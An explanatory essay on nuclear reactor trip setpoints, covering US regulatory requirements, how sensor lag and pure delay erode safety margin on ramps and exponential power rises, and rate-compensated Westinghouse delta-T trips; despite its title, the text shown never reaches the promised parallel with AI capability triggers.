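# Response Time and Rate of Change in Reactor Trip Setpoints, and the Parallel with AI Capability Triggers

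## What a reactor trip is and where its setpoint comes from

A reactor trip, or scram, automatically and rapidly shuts down a nuclear reactor by inserting its control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Instruments in every power reactor continuously measure quantities such as neutron flux (which tracks power), coolant pressure, coolant temperature and coolant flow. When one of these quantities crosses its trip setpoint, a value that engineers chose in advance, electrical circuits release the rods without requiring an operator's decision.

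The setpoint must be below the value where damage begins, because the pressure or power keeps rising after it reaches the setpoint. The sensor lags behind the quantity it measures, the relays need time to open, and the rods take a second or more to fall into the core. The sensor may also read a little low. Engineers allow for delay and error in separate calculations, so one can be right and the other wrong. US documents on pressurized water reactors, which pump hot water at high pressure between the core and steam generators, show how the two calculations fit together.

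### What the trip protects

The fuel in such a reactor is uranium oxide pellets inside thin metal tubes, called cladding, which keep the radioactive products of fission out of the coolant. The coolant circulates inside the pressure boundary, a closed system of vessel, pipes and steam generator tubes. A break in this boundary would let coolant escape and could leave the core short of cooling. The trip is meant to keep the core within its fuel design limits and protect the pressure boundary during "anticipated operational occurrences", according to *Revise Response Time Testing Definition* (2017), a draft by the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group that proposes changes to the standard license conditions of US plants. These occurrences are disturbances that a plant should expect at least once in its life, such as a sudden stop of the turbine. In rarer and worse accidents,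 the trip assists the emergency cooling systems.

Cladding fails mainly by overheating. In normal conditions, small bubbles form on the hottest rods and carry heat away efficiently. Above a certain heat flux, the bubbles merge into a film of steam that insulates the rod, and the metal temperature jumps. Engineers measure the margin to that point with the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR), which is the heat flux at which cooling of the rod would fail divided by the actual heat flux. A DNBR of 2 means that the rod could give off twice as much heat before its cooling failed. At 1, cooling is predicted to fail, and because the predictions have some scatter, analysts require a minimum somewhat above 1. No sensor measures DNBR directly because it depends on power, pressure, temperature and flow together, so the trips act on those quantities instead.

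The pressure boundary is a simpler case. If the turbine stops drawing steam while the reactor still makes heat, the coolant warms and expands, and pressure rises in the pressurizer, the tank that controls system pressure. A trip on high pressurizer pressure cuts off the source of the heat.

### From the sensor to the falling rods

A pressure trip begins with a transmitter, which turns pressure into an electrical signal. Cabinets of electronics called process racks filter and scale the signal, a step known as signal conditioning. A comparator, which plant documents call a bistable, changes state when the signal passes the setpoint. Each measured quantity normally has three or four independent channels, and voting logic calls for a trip only when at least two of them pass the setpoint. A single broken transmitter can therefore neither cause a spurious trip (a shutdown when no limit was threatened)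 nor block a real one. The logic opens the reactor trip breakers, which cut power to the electromagnetic coils that hold up the control rods, and the rods drop under their own weight.

Reagan, Tuley and colleagues (2000), in *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems*, calculated the setpoints for Unit 2 of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, a Westinghouse design, to support a request to amend the plant's license. They describe trip circuits that open the breakers when a monitored condition reaches "a preset or calculated level". Most levels are preset. For example, the reactor trips if power passes 109% of its rated value, if flow in a coolant loop falls below 90%, or if pressurizer pressure leaves the band between 1,945 and 2,375 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). A few levels are calculated continuously from other measurements, including the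 setpoint of the overtemperature delta-T trip, which limits how much the coolant's temperature rises across the reactor. A reactor trip also stops the turbine, because a turbine that kept drawing steam would overcool the water, and colder water makes the core more reactive.

Every link in this chain takes time, and accident analysts model the total delay rather than each link separately. The Technical Specifications Task Force describes this delay as "the overall or total elapsed time", which starts when the parameter "exceeds the trip setpoint value at the sensor" and ends when the equipment "reaches the required functional state". For a trip, that state is "control and shutdown rods fully inserted in the reactor core".

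The standard license conditions for Westinghouse plants define the response time of the trip system more narrowly. The clock starts at the same moment but stops at "loss of stationary gripper coil voltage", when the latch holding the rod loses power. For reactors by Combustion Engineering, another American designer, it stops when power to the rod drive mechanism fails. Neither definition includes the time the rods take to fall, which plants have to measure separately. Comparing either figure with the total in an accident analysis, without adding the fall time, would make the plant look faster than it is.

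### Four values on one scale

A high-pressure trip involves four values. The highest is the safety limit, which the pressure must never exceed if the fuel and the pressure boundary are to stay intact. Below it is the analytical limit, the value at which the accident analysis assumes that the trip signal is generated; Westinghouse documents call it the safety analysis limit. Technicians set the instrument to the trip setpoint, which is below the analytical limit. Just above the setpoint is the allowable value, the highest setting that technicians may find during a periodic test and still count the channel as fit for service without further inquiry.

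| Rung | High pressurizer pressure, Beaver Valley Unit 2 | Distance from the trip setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | above 2,405 psig | more than 30 psi |
| Analytical limit | 2,405 psig | 30 psi |
| Allowable value | 2,379 psig | 4 psi |
| Trip setpoint | 2,375 psig | 0 |
| Normal operating pressure | about 2,235 psig | 140 psi below |

The 4 psi between setpoint and allowable value is the calibration accuracy of the process racks, 0.5% of an instrument range of 800 psi. The order reverses for a variable that becomes dangerous as it falls, with the setpoint highest and the analytical limit lowest. For low water level in a steam generator, Reagan and colleagues put the trip setpoint at 16.5% of the instrument's range, the allowable value at 16.0% and the analytical limit at zero. The gap between setpoint and analytical limit is therefore 16.5% of the range, compared with under 4% for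 pressure. The same method produces both gaps, and their widths reflect how much error the engineers expect from each kind of measurement, not how fast the variable moves.

### Room for delay and room for error

Speed does matter when analysts simulate an event such as a sudden stop of the turbine at Beaver Valley. The simulated pressure climbs past 2,375 psig without causing a trip, because the analysts assume that the instrument is reading as low as its error allowance permits. The response time begins at 2,405 psig, and the pressure continues to climb while that time runs out and the rods fall. The pressure then peaks and drops. If the peak stays below the safety limit, the analysts have shown that an analytical limit of 2,405 psig is adequate with the response time they assumed. The same limit might be inadequate with a longer response time.

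The room for delay therefore lies between the analytical limit and the safety limit. The 30 psi between the analytical limit and the setpoint is for instrument error. Reagan and colleagues list sixteen terms in the error allowance, including sensor drift, calibration accuracy, temperature effects and the accuracy of the test equipment. All sixteen concern how wrong a reading might be, and none is a delay. *Westinghouse Generic Setpoint Methodology* (Tuley, 2012) gives fourteen such terms for a protection channel at any Westinghouse plant, and none of those is a delay either.

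The margin needed to cover the delay depends on how the variable changes. In the simplest case, a ramp, the variable rises or falls at a constant rate, and the change during the delay is the rate multiplied by the delay. Reactor power can instead grow in proportion to its current level, because each generation of neutrons produces the next. Engineers describe this growth by the reactor period, the time in which power grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. With a period of 10 seconds, power grows by about 10% in one second and doubles in about seven. A shorter period means a faster rise, so a delay that is harmless with a long period can be dangerous with a short one.

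Overshoot is how far the variable travels past the trip value before the shutdown reverses it. It can continue after the response time ends. Pressure, for example, may peak a little after the rods reach the bottom of the core, because fuel that was at full power holds a good deal of stored heat and the decay of fission products keeps producing more.

A trip with the correct setpoint can therefore still act too late if its channel responds slowly. Suppose pressure rises at 30 psi per second and the channel takes one second longer than the analysts assumed. The pressure then goes about 30 psi higher before the rods act on it, which is as much as the whole gap between setpoint and analytical limit at Beaver Valley. A technician checking the setpoint would not have detected the problem, because the setting would have been exactly 2,375 psig.

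Response time needs a limit and a check of its own, because engineers have already set aside most or all of the 30 psi between 2,375 and 2,405 for drift and calibration error, so plants cannot also rely on it to cover delay. On the invented ramp, a channel that reads accurately trips at 2,375, which leaves the plant a full second before pressure reaches 2,405. If the transmitter reads 25 psi low, five-sixths of that second is gone, and nobody calculated the remaining margin with delay in mind. A slightly slow channel would still probably do no harm in most real events, since Reagan and colleagues found that every trip they examined had some margin left after they subtracted the instrument error.

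### What US rules require

Section 50.36 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36) requires every power reactor license to include technical specifications, which are binding operating limits derived from the plant's safety analysis (eCFR, *Technical specifications*, text of July 9, 2026). They must contain safety limits, and a reactor that exceeds one must shut down and may not restart until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, authorizes it. They must also contain limiting safety system settings for the automatic protective devices. Where a variable has a safety limit, its setting "must be so chosen that automatic protective action will correct the abnormal situation" before the variable exceeds that limit. Even an accurate trip that begins before the variable exceeds the limit therefore does not comply if it begins too late to correct the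 situation by then.

At Beaver Valley, Reagan and colleagues treated the allowable values as the limiting safety system settings. The NRC has since moved away from relying on allowable values. According to its Regulatory Guide 1.105, Revision 4, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), many older plants adopted them without any consistent formal analysis of how their instruments would perform. Poor allowances for drift and for changing conditions around the instruments led to operating problems. When licensees later did the formal calculations, some found that the results conflicted with the settings in their own calibration procedures. NRC staff now rely on the as-found tolerance, a band on both sides of the expected setting. If technicians find a channel outside the band, even on the safe side, they have to evaluate it before returning it to service, because drift in the safe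 direction may still be a sign of a failing instrument.

In the same guide, the NRC endorses the 2018 edition of ANSI/ISA 67.04.01, an industry standard for setpoints. Earlier editions called for combining instrument errors but gave no criterion for how large each random error estimate should be. Under the 2018 edition, each estimate must cover the error with 95% probability at 95% confidence. Where data are too few for statistics, engineers must use a bounding value and document its basis. Licensees don't have to follow a regulatory guide and may use another method that supports the findings needed for their license. The technical issues in the guide include allowable values, drift and the accuracy of test equipment, but not response time.

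Another rule, 10 CFR 50.55a(h), makes documentation of setpoints mandatory by giving legal force to standards of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE 279-1971 requires setpoints to be determined and documented, and clause 6.8 of its successor, IEEE 603-1991, requires a documented method for the uncertainty allowance. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) sets out which standard applies to a plant, depending on its age. Plants with construction permits from between January 1971 and May 1999 may follow either one. Older plants may keep to the terms of their original licenses or adopt the 1991 standard, which is compulsory for applications since May 1999. IEEE 279-1971 defines a protective function as including "the initiation and completion of the protective action", although the protection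 system itself ends at the input terminals of the devices it actuates. Definitions of response time differ in the same way, since the license measures it only as far as the coils and analysts measure it until the rods are in.

The license covers response times under a different part of 10 CFR 50.36, which calls for surveillance requirements: tests and inspections that keep the plant within its limits. The standard specifications for Westinghouse plants include a requirement to verify that the trip system's response time is within limits. Those limits, in seconds, are typically not in the specifications. The Technical Specifications Task Force places them in a technical requirements manual or a similar document that the licensee controls. Beaver Valley's proposed license table publicly lists the setpoint of 2,375 psig, but the response time that makes it adequate would normally be in another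 document. The NRC also allows a plant to move its setpoint values out of the specifications under an approved control program, but no operating plant had such a program in 2017.

Some of these rules are about to change. In December 2025 the NRC proposed adding the 2018 edition of IEEE 603 to 10 CFR 50.55a. As of September 1, 2026, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the final rule for October 30. On July 1, 2026, the NRC also proposed a much wider rewrite of reactor licensing, which covers parts of the regulations that contain these sections. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the rewrite would remove "unnecessary conservatism". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance expects the final version on February 26, 2027.

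## The arithmetic of ramps, lags and delays

On a ramp, a response time uses up margin equal to the rate multiplied by the delay. Part of the delay is pure delay, a fixed wait such as the time a relay takes to open, which is the same however the signal moves. The rest comes from lag, an instrument's gradual response to its input, and depends on the shape of the signal.

### How far a lagging reading trails

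A thermometer in a coolant pipe shows where lag comes from. When the water warms, heat flows through the metal sheath to the sensing wire at a rate proportional to the temperature difference between them. The wire warms quickly at first and then more slowly as it catches up. If x is the true value, y the reading and τ (tau) the time constant, then

rate of change of y = (x − y) / τ

Engineers call an instrument that follows this equation a first-order lag. After a step change in the input, its reading covers 63.2% of the distance to the new value in one time constant.

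Suppose that x has been steady and then begins a ramp at the rate c. The gap between x and y, written g, starts at zero. It widens at the rate c as x moves away, and it narrows at the rate g/τ as the reading follows:

rate of change of g = c − g/τ

The solution that starts from zero is

g = cτ(1 − e^(−t/τ))

The gap g stops widening when g/τ equals c, so its final size is cτ. From then on the reading stays cτ below the variable. A variable that rises by c every second takes τ seconds to rise by cτ, so the instrument shows the value from τ seconds earlier.

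The gap between the true value and the reading reaches 63% of its final size after one time constant (τ), 86% after two, 95% after three and 98% after four. The reading trails by the full τ only in the limit, but the difference is under 2% after four time constants, which is two seconds for a transmitter with a time constant of half a second. If the ramp reaches the trip value sooner, the reading trails by less than τ, and an analyst who assumes the full τ overstates the delay.

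Kerlin, Miller and colleagues (1978), in *In Situ Response Time Testing of Platinum Resistance Thermometers*, derived the same result for the thermometers in pressurized water reactors. They studied ramps because safety studies generally involve them. Heat passes through several layers of a real thermometer, so one time constant rarely describes its response well. They showed that on a long ramp the reading trails the true temperature by the sum of all the time constants. A document in the NRC's files calls this the ramp asymptotic delay time. The delay does not depend on the ramp rate, but the error in the reading is the rate multiplied by the delay.

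Laboratories have traditionally tested thermometers by plunging them into flowing water and timing the first 63.2% of the response. Kerlin and colleagues calculated that this time is always a little longer than the ramp delay, by less than 2% if the second time constant is a fifth of the first, as is typical. Using the plunge-test time for a ramp is therefore slightly cautious.

### From seconds to margin

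After the reading reaches the trip value, the electronics and the rods add their own delays, which a simple calculation can treat as pure delays. If D is the total, including the lag, then on a long ramp

overshoot = c × D

and the highest safe trip value is

safety limit − c × D

This is the highest value that analysts could use as the analytical limit, with the setpoint lower still.

In an invented example, pressure rises at 50 psi per second, the transmitter has a time constant of 0.5 seconds, the electronics take another 0.5 seconds, and the rods take 1.5 seconds more to fall far enough to stop the rise. The total delay of 2.5 seconds produces an overshoot of 125 psi. The transmitter lag and the electronics account for 25 psi each and the rods for the other 75.

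If the safety limit were 2,700 psig, the trip would have to act at 2,575 psig or lower. At double the rate, 100 psi per second, the overshoot is 250 psi and the highest safe trip value drops to 2,450 psig. Doubling the rate again lowers it to 2,200 psig, which is below Beaver Valley's normal operating pressure of about 2,235 psig, so a plant with that trip value could not run.

A fixed trip value therefore protects only up to some rate:

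fastest protected ramp = (safety limit − trip value) / D

With the trip at 2,450 psig, the fastest protected ramp in the example is 100 psi per second. A better transmitter would help only a little because most of the delay is in the rods. Eliminating the lag entirely would cut the total delay to 2.0 seconds and raise the protected rate to 125 psi per second.

The one second assumed in the example for the sensor and electronics is close to what real plants allow. The NRC's *Reactor Protective Instrumentation Response Times*, a table for one plant, limits the high pressurizer pressure trip to 1.15 seconds. The NRC's 1990 table of the same name, for another plant, limits it to 0.90 seconds. Both tables use the terms of Combustion Engineering, whose response times exclude the time the rods take to fall. With the same 1.5 seconds added for the rods, the 50 psi per second ramp would overshoot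 by about 133 psi at the first plant and 120 psi at the second. Some other trips have much shorter limits, such as 0.40 seconds for high power in the 1990 table and 0.58 seconds for low coolant flow in the first table, presumably because power and flow can change faster than pressure.

The formula makes no allowance for a channel that slows with age. A common rule of thumb in the process industries is that the response time should be less than half the time between the trip point and the hazard. InstMC, Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control, has published a discussion of the possible basis for this rule. In the example, a trip at 2,450 psig leaves five seconds before a 50 psi ramp reaches the safety limit. The response takes 2.5 seconds, which is right at the rule's threshold. The remaining 2.5 seconds could absorb a doubling of the delay or of the ramp rate, but not both.

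### How the signal's shape changes the delay

The ramp formula uses one figure for lag, and whether one is enough was a practical question in Canada in the 1990s. *Dynamic Response of the SDS Flow-Measurement System in CANDU* (Koslowsky, Hinds and colleagues, 1999) describes a program to measure, readjust and validate the response time of the flow instruments in the shutdown systems. The program began in the fall of 1997 at Darlington, an Ontario station with reactors of the Canadian heavy-water design, CANDU.

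In a companion paper, *The Measurement and Analysis of the Dynamic Response of Alarm Units* (1999), H. W. Hinds of Atomic Energy of Canada studied one link in the chain, the alarm unit, which is a comparator with an output relay. He pointed out that the unit also contains an amplifier, which lags, and that the relay adds a pure delay. He calculated how a unit with a 20-millisecond lag and a 10-millisecond delay responds to four signals.

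| Input signal | Response time |
|---|---|
| Long, slow ramp | 30 ms |
| Short, fast ramp | 24 ms |
| Step that ends 5% past the setpoint | 68 ms |
| Step that ends 110% past the setpoint | 22 ms |

On the slow ramp, the unit takes the full 20 milliseconds plus 10. On the fast ramp, the delay is shorter because the signal reaches the setpoint before the gap has opened fully, but this is no safer. By Hinds's formula, a 24-millisecond delay corresponds to a ramp that reaches the setpoint about 10 milliseconds after it starts. By the time the relay opens, the signal has risen past the setpoint by 2.4 times the distance it covered to reach it. On a ramp that takes 100 milliseconds to reach the setpoint, the signal rises only 0.3 times that distance during the 30-millisecond delay.

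The long wait after the small step has a different cause. A lagging reading slows down as it nears its final value, and here the final value is barely above the setpoint. The formula for a step is

response time = pure delay − τ × ln(1 − 1/A)

where ln is the natural logarithm and A is the size of the step divided by the distance from the starting value to the setpoint. It gives about 71 and 23 milliseconds for the two steps, slightly more than the figures Hinds printed. As A approaches 1, the response time grows without limit. Since the variable in that case has stopped just above the setpoint, the long wait does harm only if the safety limit is very close or if the variable does damage by staying at that level.

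Hinds then criticized the common design practice of adding the time constants of an amplifier's stages and treating the total as a single lag. This is correct on a long, slow ramp, as Kerlin and colleagues had shown, but after a large, sudden step the single lag responds faster than the real amplifier. The output of a single lag starts to move at full speed the moment the input jumps. With two stages in series, the second stage's input doesn't change until the first stage's output moves, so the final output starts out flat.

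Hinds compared units with one 20-millisecond lag, two 10-millisecond lags and three 6.67-millisecond lags, all with the same 10-millisecond relay. All three take 30 milliseconds on a slow ramp. For a step three times as large as the distance to the setpoint, the equations give about 18 milliseconds for one lag, 22 for two and 24 for three. A designer who replaced the three lags with one would therefore understate the delay by about a quarter. For a step that ends just past the setpoint, the single lag would overstate the delay, which is the safe direction.

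Hinds's remedy keeps the single lag but chooses its time constant and pure delay so that the model is never faster than the device. Technicians apply steps of different sizes and plot the response time against −ln(1 − 1/A). If the device has only one lag, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the time constant and whose intercept is the pure delay. If it has several, the points form a curve, and Hinds draws the straight line that touches it from above.

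He tested the method on a bench circuit equivalent to an alarm unit, with amplifier stages of 30.5, 20.0 and 14.7 milliseconds that he could switch in or out and a relay that took 44.2 milliseconds.

| Stages in use | Slow-ramp time, calculated | Slow-ramp time, measured | Fitted time constant + pure delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.7 ms | 78.2 ms | 30.9 + 47.5 = 78.4 ms |
| Two | 94.7 ms | 99.3 ms | 40.5 + 61.9 = 102.4 ms |
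| Three | 109.4 ms | 114.8 ms | 43.5 + 75.4 = 118.9 ms |

All three measured times are just under 5% longer than the calculated ones. Hinds suspected that the relay took closer to 48 milliseconds, which would account for most of the difference. On a ramp of 50 psi per second, pressure changes by only a quarter of a psi in five milliseconds, so the discrepancy hardly matters. But it shows that a delay calculated from the parts can be too short even when the engineer built the circuit and knows every component.

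The last column shows how the remedy works. The time constants of the three stages add up to 65.2 milliseconds, but the fitted time constant is only 43.5. The fit compensates with a longer pure delay, raised from 44.2 to 75.4 milliseconds, to represent the flat start of the real response. The fit's errors were below 10% everywhere and always on the safe side.

Hinds proposed that purchasers specify a time constant and a pure delay, and require the device to respond to any input at least as fast as a first-order device with those two values. He had tested only ramps and steps on one circuit, so "any input" goes further than his evidence. In theory, the device will meet this requirement for any signal that only rises, because such a signal is equivalent to a series of small upward steps, and the fitted model responds more slowly than the device to each one. The device may not meet it for a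 signal that rises, dips and rises again.

### When power grows by a factor

A reactor's power can grow exponentially, which makes the margin a ratio. With a constant period T, power is

P = P₀ × e^(t/T)

where P₀ is the starting power. nuceng.ca's *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004), a set of Canadian course notes, points out that the logarithm of power then rises at a constant rate. In other words, exponential growth is a ramp on a logarithmic scale. The rate of this ramp is 1/T, so during a pure delay D the logarithm rises by D/T, and the power itself grows by the factor e^(D/T).

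The cost of a lag follows from the same equation as before. Once the start of the rise has died away, the reading grows with the same period as the power, so its rate of change is y/T. Setting that equal to (P − y)/τ gives

P = y × (1 + τ/T)

The true power is always 1 + τ/T times the reading, so the instrument trips T × ln(1 + τ/T) seconds late. The next table compares a pure delay of 0.5 seconds with a lag of 0.5 seconds.

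| Reactor period | Power growth during a 0.5 s pure delay | Power growth caused by a 0.5 s lag | Time lost to the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1.05 times | 1.05 times | 0.49 s |
| 1 s | 1.65 times | 1.50 times | 0.41 s |
| 0.1 s | 148 times | 6 times | 0.18 s |

A lag always delays the trip by less than a pure delay equal to its time constant would. Treating the whole time constant as pure delay is therefore conservative, although at very short periods the result is far too pessimistic to be useful. If a channel has both a lag and a delay, their factors multiply.

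With a one-second period and a half-second delay, a trip at 109% of rated power lets power reach about 180%. A trip at 25% under the same conditions lets it reach about 41%. Power grows by the same factor in both cases, but the overshoot is 71 percentage points with the higher trip and 16 with the lower one. This is a good reason to use a lower trip during startup, when the reactor need not be near full power.

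The highest safe trip value is now the limit divided by e^(D/T), and the shortest period that a fixed trip value can protect against is

shortest protected period = D / ln(limit / trip value)

If the limit is 1.5 times the trip value and the delay is 0.5 seconds, the trip protects against periods as short as about 1.2 seconds. Protecting against a period half as long requires squaring the ratio, to 2.25. As with pressure, engineers would soon have to set the trip value below the reactor's normal operating power. This is one reason some trips respond to the rate of change.

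The delay can also be longest where growth is fastest. At very low power, few neutrons reach the detector and the count fluctuates randomly, so an instrument has to average over a longer time to give a steady reading. According to TU Dresden's notes on reactor start-up, measurements at low neutron flux therefore need detectors with "a sluggish time response", and the display lags behind the real change. A shorter time constant would reduce the lag but let through more noise, which can cause spurious trips.

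### Where real transients leave the formulas

Simulations of research reactors show the limits of the exponential formula. Slides from TRTR (2022), a meeting of US research reactor operators, describe a simulated start-up accident at the 20-megawatt NBSR, in which a control rod withdraws steadily from a power of 100 watts. Power rises almost exponentially and the reactor trips at 26 megawatts. Power then peaks at between 37.6 and 42.0 megawatts, or 1.45 to 1.62 times the trip value, depending on the fuel and how far the core is through its cycle. The slides attribute the spread to differences in how quickly the rods take effect after the trip, which are lost if the rods are treated as a pure delay.

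The formula is much less accurate when the period is changing. Stoll, Day and Luxat (2010), in *The Development of Trip Coverage Maps for the McMaster Nuclear Reactor*, simulated a fresh fuel assembly falling into the core of a Canadian university reactor that was shut down. Power rose from 1 watt to the trip value of 6.875 megawatts in 1.72 seconds, then peaked 0.05 seconds later at 33.4 megawatts, almost five times the trip value. The average period over the whole rise was 0.1 seconds, which would give a peak of only about 11 megawatts, a third of the simulated one. The assembly was still falling into place when the trip came, so the core was becoming more reactive and the period was shortening, to about 0.03 seconds between the trip and the peak.

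The fuel was not damaged. Its temperature peaked at 130 °C, well below the limits that Stoll and colleagues used, because the burst was too short to release much heat. A large power overshoot can be harmless if it lasts a few hundredths of a second, but a much smaller one may cause damage if it lasts for minutes.

Feedback can also slow the rise. Water expands as it warms and slows neutrons less effectively, and hotter fuel absorbs more of them without fission. Both effects reduce reactivity, the measure of how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow. In another of the McMaster simulations, someone quickly pulls a sample out of the core at 1.24 megawatts and every trip fails. Power jumps, climbs slowly and settles at 3.67 megawatts with the hottest fuel at 137 °C, whereas under a formula with a constant period it would grow forever.

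The same trip value can leave a wide or narrow safety margin, depending on the event. In *A Comparison of the PARET/ANL and RELAP5/MOD3 Codes*, Woodruff, Hanan and colleagues (1996) used two computer codes to simulate a 10-megawatt benchmark reactor defined by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The reactor trips at 12 megawatts, and its rods start to move 25 milliseconds later. When reactivity rose slowly, power peaked at 12.3 megawatts in one code and 12.4 in the other, and the fuel peaked at about 81 °C. When reactivity rose more than 30 times as fast for half a second, with the same trip value and delay, the fuel reached 188 °C in one code and 196 °C in the other.

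That benchmark core used low-enriched fuel. *TRACE Code Application to Low Operating Pressure Research Reactor Safety Analysis* (Rais, Novog and Hamidouche, 2014) also gives results for a highly enriched core with the same trip and delay and a slow ramp about a tenth faster. In seven codes, its power peaked between 13.5 and 14.9 megawatts, an overshoot of at least 1.5 megawatts, compared with 0.3 or 0.4 in the results of Woodruff and colleagues. The slightly faster ramp can hardly explain so large a difference. Weaker feedback probably explains much of it, because highly enriched fuel has little uranium-238, which absorbs more neutrons as it heats up. The codes' peak powers were within about 10% of each other, but their overshoots differed by a factor of two.

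Pressure ramps also change slope, for example when relief valves open and slow the rise. Multiplying the rate by the delay gives a safe bound only if the rate used is the fastest between the trip value and the peak, and finding that rate requires simulating the whole plant.

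## Trips that respond to the rate of change

A fixed trip value has to leave enough margin for the fastest rise the plant must survive, which is more than slower rises need. A trip that acted earlier in a fast rise and later in a slow one would let the plant run closer to its limits with the same protection. Engineers do this by adding a term proportional to the reading's rate of change. The reading plus L times its rate of change is a forecast of the value L seconds later, if the rate stays constant.

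### A forecast in place of a reading

Suppose that a trip acts when the forecast reaches a value S. On a ramp at the rate c, the forecast is cL ahead of the variable, so the trip acts when the variable itself is at S − cL. During the total delay D the variable rises by another cD, which gives

peak = S + c × (D − L)

If L equals D, the peak is S at every rate. In the earlier example, the safety limit is 2,700 psig and the total delay is 2.5 seconds. A perfect forecast trip with S at 2,700 would act at 2,575 psig on a ramp of 50 psi per second and at 2,450 psig on a ramp of 100, the highest safe trip values for those ramps. On a very slow rise, it would act just below 2,700. A real trip would need a lower setpoint to allow for instrument error and for ramps that steepen after the trip.

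Even a trip that forecasts pressure can't protect against the fastest ramps. If pressure starts from its normal 2,235 psig and the trip acts at the first instant, pressure still rises for 2.5 seconds, so any ramp faster than 186 psi per second will pass 2,700 psig. That limit is still much higher than the 100 psi per second that a fixed trip at 2,450 psig can handle.

A pure rate term would magnify the smallest flicker in the signal without limit, so designers put a lag on it. The result is lead-lag compensation, in which the output y follows the input x according to

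τ2 × (rate of change of y) + y = x + τ1 × (rate of change of x)

Control engineers write this as the transfer function (1 + τ1 s)/(1 + τ2 s), where s stands for "the rate of change of". The lead time constant τ1 sets how strongly the rate counts, and the lag time constant τ2 sets how quickly the circuit responds to it. If the input is a ramp that starts from zero at the rate r, the output is

y = r × [t + (τ1 − τ2)(1 − e^(−t/τ2))]

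Once the exponential term has decayed, the output is r(τ1 − τ2) above the input, so it runs τ1 − τ2 seconds ahead. *Design Bases for the Thermal Overpower ΔT and Thermal Overtemperature ΔT Trip*, a Westinghouse report by Ellenberger, Chen and colleagues (1977), gives 8 seconds of lead and 3 seconds of lag as typical for one temperature signal. On a ramp of 1 °F per second, this circuit is 3.2 °F ahead after three seconds and eventually 5 °F ahead.

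The lead is meant to cancel a delay elsewhere. Suppose the signal comes from a thermometer with a 5-second lag. On a long ramp, this lag and the other 3-second lag add together, and the 8-second lead is subtracted, so the total delay is 5 + 3 − 8 = 0 seconds. Early in the ramp, the cancellation is incomplete.

| Time since a 1 °F per second ramp began | Thermometer alone reads low by | Thermometer with lead-lag reads low by |
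|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 1.6 °F | 1.2 °F |
| 5 s | 3.2 °F | 1.3 °F |
| 10 s | 4.3 °F | 0.7 °F |
| 20 s | 4.9 °F | 0.1 °F |

The circuit removes almost all of the error after 20 seconds but only about a quarter after two seconds, so it helps little when a rise reaches the trip value that quickly.

A related circuit, the rate-lag unit, has the transfer function τs/(1 + τs). On a ramp of slope r, its output climbs to rτ and stays there. When the input is steady, its output is zero whatever the input's level, whereas a lead-lag unit passes on the level plus an advance. Designers can therefore use a rate-lag unit to make a trip stricter while a variable is changing without affecting the setpoint in steady operation.

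### The overtemperature and overpower delta-T trips

Westinghouse plants use both circuits in a pair of trips based on delta-T (ΔT), the temperature difference between the water leaving the reactor in the hot leg and the water returning in the cold leg. At constant flow, ΔT is nearly proportional to reactor power. The overtemperature trip protects against departure from nucleate boiling, and the overpower trip keeps the center of the fuel pellets from melting. The reactor trips when the measured ΔT exceeds the calculated setpoint in two channels.

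Ellenberger and colleagues wrote their report because the NRC had asked how Westinghouse derived these setpoints, and the agency accepted the method in 1986. As a percentage of the full-power ΔT, the overtemperature setpoint is

K1 − K2 × [(1 + τ1 s)/(1 + τ2 s)] × (T − T₀) + K3 × (P − P₀) − f(ΔI)

K1 is a fixed starting value. In the report's worked example, the core could tolerate 121.6% at normal pressure and temperature, and subtracting 9.6 points for instrument error leaves a K1 of 112.0%. T is the average of the hot-leg and cold-leg temperatures, and T₀ is its normal value. In steady operation, each degree Fahrenheit above T₀ lowers the setpoint by 0.95 points, because hotter water is closer to boiling. P is pressure, and a drop of 100 psi below the normal P₀ lowers the setpoint by 6.7 points, because lower pressure also brings the water closer to boiling. The last term depends on ΔI,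 the difference in neutron flux between the top and bottom halves of the core. It lowers the setpoint when power is concentrated too heavily in one half, because the hottest rods then have less margin than one would estimate from the average.

Only the temperature term in this equation has a dynamic part. The typical lead is 30 seconds and the typical lag is 4 seconds, so on a long ramp the term runs 26 seconds ahead of the actual temperature. Suppose the reactor is at 100% ΔT and the average temperature begins to rise by 0.2 °F per second. The setpoint would fall to 100% after about 37 seconds, when the water was 7.5 °F too hot. Without compensation, this would take about 63 seconds, and the water would be 12.7 °F too hot.

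The 26-second lead is much longer than the delay in any thermometer or pipe. Ellenberger and colleagues attribute the term to piping lag and instrument delay, but they chose its constants by simulating the whole system, to meet the limits in the accident analyses and make spurious trips less likely. The extra lead presumably also makes up for later delays, such as the time the rods take to fall.

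The overpower setpoint has a different form:

K4 − K5 × [τ3 s/(1 + τ3 s)] × T − K6 × (T − T₀) − f(ΔI)

K4 is 108.4% in the example. The K6 term is small, 0.11 points per degree, and corrects for changes in water's density and heat capacity with temperature, which slightly alter the relation between ΔT and power. The K5 term is a rate-lag unit that allows for the delay in the pipes and thermometers. Ellenberger and colleagues found that the best values were a K5 of 2 points per degree and a τ3 of 10 seconds. On the ramp of 0.2 °F per second, the term eventually lowers the setpoint by 4 points, and it disappears when the temperature stops rising. A steady high temperature need not lower this setpoint much, because the overpower limit hardly depends on the temperature itself.

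Electronics also compensate the measured ΔT before comparing it with either setpoint. *Reactor Trip System Instrumentation Trip Setpoints* (1988), the license table for the McGuire plant in North Carolina, sets the typical values as limits.

| Signal and circuit | Ellenberger and colleagues, typical | McGuire, limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ΔT, lead | 8 s | at least 8 s | offsets thermometer and pipe delays |
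| Measured ΔT, lag | 3 s | at most 3 s | keeps the lead from magnifying noise without limit |
| Average temperature, lead | 30 s | at least 28 s | offsets the same delays and brings the trip forward |
| Average temperature, lag | 4 s | at most 4 s | limits noise |
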